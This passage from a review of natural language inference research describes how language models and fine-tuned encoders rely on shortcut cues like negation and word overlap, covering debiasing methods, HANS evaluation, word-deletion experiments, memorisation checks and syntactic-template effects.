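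Ravichander and colleagues then removed the hidden cue from the data. Debiasing now raised accuracy on comparing numbers from 86.7% to 95.2%, but accuracy on the pronoun task stayed close to chance, at 52.8%. Debiasing can help a model use an ability only if the model can learn that ability from the training data.

These datasets are artificial and have only two cues, so the results do not show how often such switching happens on MNLI. The results do make switching a plausible explanation for why some methods help on HANS but not on the stress tests.

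A model may also retain information about a cue that it no longer follows. The InterpoLL study found that word overlap was easier to extract from BERT's vectors after training with a product of experts than after ordinary training, but this doesn't mean that the model used it. The study reports identical extraction figures for the product of experts and Just Train Twice on all three cues it tested, which may be a copying error.

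### Why HANS is a poor judge

A method's score on HANS is hard to trust if its developers used HANS to make choices about the method. Clark and colleagues tuned a setting in one variant on the test set itself because they had no suitable development set, and they acknowledge this as an important caveat. Their later paper, *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020), instead kept the same settings for HANS that were chosen for the hard MNLI items, which are those that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

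This solves only part of the problem, because a method's design can also draw on knowledge of the test. Two of the five features in the 2019 shortcut model check for a subsequence and for full word overlap, two of the three heuristics that HANS targets. Kirichenko and colleagues note that even methods that train without group labels generally choose their settings using validation data rich in minority groups.

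The length of training can also confound the comparison. He and colleagues trained ordinary BERT for four passes through the data and debiased BERT for eight, because the debiased model learned more slowly. BERT's accuracy on HANS keeps rising for about ten passes even without debiasing, so a fair comparison would need an ordinary model trained for just as long.

Datasets that were not used to design a method provide a better check of it. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, product-of-experts training raised BERT's HANS score by 11 points but barely changed its accuracy on SNLI, which was 80.2%, compared with 80.1% after ordinary training.

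## Do the same cues carry large language models?

Debiasing changes how a model learns from labelled examples, but most people use large language models without any such training, by putting the task and the two sentences in a prompt. The web text these models learned from may still contain MNLI itself, or other writing with the same cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried to separate these two possibilities by deleting words from the test items.

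### Accuracy without nouns

They and two colleagues had already done this to fine-tuned encoders in 2021 and 2022. Removing every noun turns the SNLI pair about the woman selling bamboo sticks into roughly "A selling talking to two on a loading" and "A is not taking for any of her". A person can hardly label such a pair, but it still contains the "not" that hints at contradiction. RoBERTa-base scored 87.9% on intact MNLI items and 72.8% on items without nouns. When the training items lacked nouns too, it scored 77.5%. New runs in 2026 came within 0.2 points of all these scores.

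If a language model also keeps much of its accuracy after the deletion, it may be recognising items it saw in training, even in damaged form. Its accuracy should then fall less on items whose text occurs in its training data than on other items. Alternatively, the model may be relying on cues that remain. Its accuracy should then fall less on items that a hypothesis-only classifier can solve, but only until the deletion removes the cue words as well.

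Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight language models in 2026. Four have downloadable weights: Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B, and OLMo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The other four ran on a cloud service: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7. For comparison, they fine-tuned four encoders, including BERT and RoBERTa, and used the RoBERTa-large model that Nie and colleagues trained for ANLI. Their 19 perturbations remove one or more word classes, shuffle the words or remove the premise. They tested the cloud models on 400 items per task, using ten versions of the items, or five for Grok.

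Damaged input also pushes language models toward a single answer. Muse Glimmer gave the same answer to 96% of MNLI items when their nouns were removed, compared with 63% when the items were intact. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted each answer's average score over all items from its score on each item, then picked the answer with the highest result. This removes a constant preference without using the correct labels. DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems to keep 22% of its margin over chance by raw accuracy and 49% after the correction.

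That margin is the basis of their main measure, the retained share:

*R* = 100 · (*s*pert − *c*) / (*s*clean − *c*)

Here *s*clean and *s*pert are the scores on intact and perturbed items, and *c* is chance accuracy. For RoBERTa on MNLI without nouns, *R* = 100 · (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3) ≈ 72. The table gives *R* in %, with the ANLI figures averaged over the three rounds:

| System | MNLI, intact (accuracy) | MNLI, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | MNLI, no verbs | ANLI, no verbs |
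|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 72 | 24 | 81 | 66 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 19 | 79 | 49 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 14 | 76 | 50 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 29 | 74 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 26 | 71 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 25 | 64 | 58 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 25 | 66 | 56 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 23 | 50 | 47 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 43 | 38 | 60 | 68 |

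When the nouns are removed, every system that answers directly keeps 36% to 72% of its margin on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers were trying to fool a strong model. The 36% is probably too low, because it comes from Mistral Large 3, which doesn't return the answer scores needed for the correction. Size makes little difference, as the two OLMo models show. Putting five examples without nouns in the prompt didn't help the OLMo models any more than five intact examples did.

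Grok 4.7, the only model that reasons before answering, keeps about the same share on ANLI as on MNLI. With 400 items, the sampling error on its MNLI share is roughly 13 points either way, so this is only weak evidence about reasoning models. Its modest accuracy on intact MNLI items may be due as much to the labels as to the model. Madaan and colleagues looked at 40 MNLI items where the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's answer differed from the label, and found some ambiguity in every one. In one, the premise is "I thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's", and the hypothesis is "I thought I would like working on Liddy's campaign the best". MNLI's label is neutral, but the model chose entailment, and so did 66 of 100 people.

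### Memorised items or surviving cues?

The training text of OLMo is public, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could search it for 13-word sequences from the test items. They used the data for OLMo 2 because the index for OLMo 3 did not exist yet. They found the premises of 72% and 71% of the items in ANLI's first two rounds, but 21% of those in MNLI. Long hypotheses from either dataset rarely appeared. After the deletion, models did worse on ANLI than on MNLI, the opposite of what we would expect if familiar text made them robust.

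They also compared items with and without a matching premise within each dataset. Across the four open models, four test sets and five perturbations, 7 of 80 comparisons had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero, and chance alone would produce about 4. The differences went in both directions. Madaan and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with two Llama-style models they trained themselves. Text overlap with the training data did not inflate the models' NLI scores, and almost none of HANS occurred in that data.

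Neither search would find a paraphrased copy of a benchmark, and nobody outside the companies can search the training data of the cloud models.

The evidence for cues comes from dividing MNLI into easy and hard items, as Gururangan and colleagues did. Easy items are those the hypothesis-only classifier got right, which here were 54.3% of the total. OLMo 3 32B's accuracy fell less on easy items than on hard ones, and the difference was 7.5 points without nouns, 10.2 points with shuffled words, and 18.1 points without the premise. When only nouns and verbs remained, which removes "not", "no" and "never", accuracy fell more on easy items than on hard ones. OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.8-27B showed the same pattern.

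The cloud models did not show the same pattern. On MNLI, removing nouns lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 9.2 points more on easy items than on hard ones, while Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 showed no reliable difference under any perturbation. They may use cues that this classifier can't detect, such as word overlap, or they may have memorised parts of MNLI after all.

The full results also suggest that negation matters more on MNLI than on ANLI. The tagging scheme classes "not" and "never" as adverbs. Without adverbs, the open models keep 73% to 77% of their margin on MNLI and 82% to 84% on ANLI. Adverbs are the only single word class whose removal clearly reduces the margin more on MNLI. Adding adverbs back to items with only nouns and verbs raises the retained share by 19 to 24 points on MNLI, but by at most 5 on ANLI. Because removing "not" also changes what a sentence means, these figures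 don't show how much of the loss comes from the missing cue and how much from the lost meaning.

The ANLI results fit the account less well. Without the premise, GPT-4o keeps 26% of its margin on MNLI and 37% on ANLI, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Muse Glimmer also keep more on ANLI. If ANLI's hypotheses had far fewer cues, the models would probably keep less of their margin there than on MNLI. A likely reason they keep more is that ANLI's hypotheses are often about people and events in Wikipedia, so a model that has learned many facts can guess which are true.

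Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found a clear case of this in BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with passages of evidence. A classifier given only the 1,519 yes/no questions did no better on recent test sets than always giving the more common answer, so the questions seem to contain few cues. Yet five language models kept 64% to 89% of their margin over chance without the evidence, probably because they had already learned the answers. The margin was based on how well the models' scores ranked "yes" items above "no" items.

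### New items that no model had seen

To rule out memorisation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made new NLI items. They took premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026 and had two language models that were not being tested, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, write a hypothesis for each label in two styles. For the MNLI style, the models were given MNLI's original instructions and some of its training pairs. For the cue-free style, they were told to avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions.

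Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended labels. The researchers kept a pair only if their labels matched the intended one and nobody reported a problem. This left 168 MNLI-style and 148 cue-free pairs. Another 52 pairs, made from the first and current versions of new Wikipedia articles, bring the total to 368.

The table shows the retained share in %:

| Model | No nouns: MNLI style | No nouns: cue-free | Only nouns and verbs: MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs: cue-free |
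|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | not tested | not tested |

Without nouns, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style items than on the cue-free items, but without function words, all seven models tested kept more on the cue-free items. Memorisation can't explain this, since the items are newer than the models' training data. Removing nouns also lowered accuracy by 11 to 28 points less on the MNLI-style items that the hypothesis-only classifier solves than on the other MNLI-style items. This difference was statistically significant for every model except OLMo 3 32B. The cloud models can therefore use such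 cues, even though they showed no sign of doing so on MNLI.

The agreement among eight models is weaker support than it seems, because they all answered the same 316 items, so any accidental difference between the two sets would affect every model. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer. Most items have a label from only one volunteer, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. The hypothesis-only classifier scored 65.5% on the MNLI-style items, 11 points more than on MNLI itself, so these items exaggerate MNLI's patterns. All the results for language models come from a single prompt per task.

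The eight models scored 93% to 98% on intact cue-free items, so they can evidently draw these inferences without an obvious cue. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore argue that a model can get the same high MNLI score by inference, by cues or by some of each, not that the models fail to understand the sentences.

### HANS scores of language models

HANS can distinguish between the two routes for one kind of cue, word overlap, because relying on it leads to the wrong answer on half of the items. Several groups have tested language models on HANS. In *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025) prompted three open models without letting them reason first, giving them either no examples or three from MNLI. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned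 two smaller models on 1,000 MNLI items.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Use | HANS overall (%) | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 | Prompted with examples | 52.3 | *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, April 2026 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | Prompted, no examples / three | 65.5 / 69.9 | Sun and colleagues, 2025 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | Prompted, no examples / three | 73.7 / 76.5 | Sun and colleagues, 2025 |
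| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 | Prompted, no examples / three | 76.2 / 79.8 | Sun and colleagues, 2025 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | Fine-tuned | 69.6 | Gao and colleagues, September 2026 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7 | Fine-tuned | 72.2 | Gao and colleagues, September 2026 |

Larger models do better, as Madaan and colleagues also found for Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model they trained from scratch still scored at chance on HANS after 2 trillion tokens (word pieces). But size does not make up for a lack of suitable training. Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters scored slightly below the 82.1% that Bhargava and colleagues got from a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, which is several hundred times smaller. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026.

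The overall scores could conceal the same one-sided errors that BERT made. Gao and colleagues report the two halves of HANS separately (accuracy in %):

| Training on 1,000 MNLI items | Llama 3.1 8B, entailed | Llama 3.1 8B, not entailed | Qwen 2.5 7B, entailed | Qwen 2.5 7B, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9 | 39.2 | 99.2 | 45.1 |
| With a warning in the prompt | 98.9 | 42.3 | 99.5 | 43.4 |
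| With their own method | 98.7 | 47.5 | 99.0 | 50.3 |

After ordinary training, both models answer "entailment" on more than half the items where that is wrong and almost all the items where it is right. They still do much better than the original BERT, which got 12% of the non-entailed items right after training on all of MNLI. A random 1,000 MNLI items would contain, on average, between 0.3 and 2 exceptions to the word overlap rule, depending on whose count one uses, so the models must have acquired most of their resistance to the shortcut before fine-tuning.

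The method in the last row uses a written description of the shortcut as part of the training loss:

*L* = *L*₀ + λ(*L*₊ − γ*L*₋)

*L*₀ is the ordinary loss. *L*₊ is the loss when the input begins with an instruction to use the full meaning of both sentences, and *L*₋ is the loss when it begins with an instruction to go by matching words. Training makes the correct label more likely after the first instruction and, with a small weight of γ = 0.1, less likely after the second. At test time, the model receives neither instruction. The gain on non-entailed items was 5 to 8 points. The instructions describe all three heuristics that HANS tests, so the result doesn't show that the method would help against a shortcut nobody had described.

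Part of the problem for Gemma 3 1B may be that it makes too little use of the grammar it has learned. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* identifies a few attention heads (components that pass information between words) that link a word like "who" to the gap it fills, such as the missing object after "liked" in "the man knows who the teacher liked". Multiplying the output of these heads by 1.5 raised the model's HANS score from 52.3% to 54.9%, and multiplying it by 0.8 lowered the score to 51.6%. With 30,000 test items, the gain is too large to be sampling error, but the model remains close to chance.

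In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns by imitating a larger "teacher", as smaller models often do. Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, report that the student falls further behind the teacher on text from new sources than on familiar text. They use GPT-4.1-mini to paraphrase each training item and weight the item by exp(−*D*/τ), where *D* is how much the teacher's answers vary across the paraphrases and τ sets how strongly that variation lowers the weight. On NLI, this raised average accuracy on new sources by 4.3 points over ordinary distillation. However, the teacher's answers can also stay the same because it follows a cue that survives the paraphrasing, and the student would then learn that cue with full weight.

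### Several cues at once

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the November 2025 version of GPT-5.1 relies on cues. They selected 3,000 MNLI items whose two sentences an automatic measure rated as very similar in meaning, with equal numbers of each label. GPT-5.1 answered "entailment" for 40.7% of them and "neutral" for 24.0%. On 3,000 items with dissimilar sentences, the figures were 24.7% and 44.0%. The similarity of the sentences, or something that goes with it, therefore influences the model's errors, since a fixed preference for one answer can't explain a shift in both directions.

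They then built items in which three or five such cues all favour entailment, although only a third of the items are entailments. In these, the hypothesis is shorter than the premise, repeats most of its words, is similar in meaning, contains a word like "might", or refers to a person in a mostly male occupation as "he". The scores are accuracy in %, without and with reasoning before the answer:

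| Model | Three cues | Three cues, reasoning | Five cues | Five cues, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 68.6 | 71.4 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7 | 87.9 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5 | 81.7 | 54.7 | 56.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9 | 82.3 | 61.1 | 63.4 |

The researchers conclude that cues that do little harm alone can together mislead even strong models. But the low scores on five cues may have a simpler cause. In the neutral items, the premise introduces someone with a unisex name, such as Morgan the plumber, and the hypothesis says what "he" might do. The intended answer is neutral because the premise doesn't say that Morgan is a man. Most readers would probably assume that "he" is Morgan and answer "entailment". Someone who did this every time and made no other mistake would score 66.7%, not far above the models. This would also explain why reasoning helps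 so little on these items.

### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

Language models can also pick up cues unrelated to NLI datasets. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies syntactic templates, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech. In its opening example, a model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" may give the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is nonsense with much the same sequence of parts of speech.

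They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern, in deliberately vague words. A place and its country, for example, appeared in the form "… is generally understood to have a fundamental association with …". They then tested the facts in their usual pattern and in one that belonged to another subject, such as the genre of a creative work. For the 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy in % was:

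| Wording of the pattern | Usual subject | Pattern from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | 93 | 56 |
| Random words of the same classes | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84 | 50 |

In sentences with the usual pattern, replacing words with their antonyms did not change accuracy, so the model made little use of what the sentence said about the two things. But replacing words with random ones of the same classes reduced accuracy to 13%. The sequence of word classes alone was therefore not enough to keep accuracy high, and the nonsense question about Paris is not a typical example of these models' behavior.

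The drop with another subject's pattern is also less of an error than it looks. The training sentences were worded so vaguely that only the pattern showed which kind of fact to supply. A model that stops naming countries when it sees the pattern for genres is applying what it learned from those sentences.

Shaib and colleagues looked for the effect in models they had not trained, using instruction templates from FlanV2, a collection of training tasks that includes a version of SNLI with explanations. They called a template familiar for an item if the model answered correctly with its exact wording, and foreign otherwise. They then replaced words in the templates with synonyms. On the SNLI items, OLMo 2 7B's accuracy was 61% with familiar templates and 46% with foreign ones. The figures were 44% and 21% for GPT-4o, and 84% and 81% for Llama 4 Maverick.

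Sorting this way makes some gap almost inevitable, because a template that led to a wrong answer will often do so again after a small change of wording. The researchers call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2.
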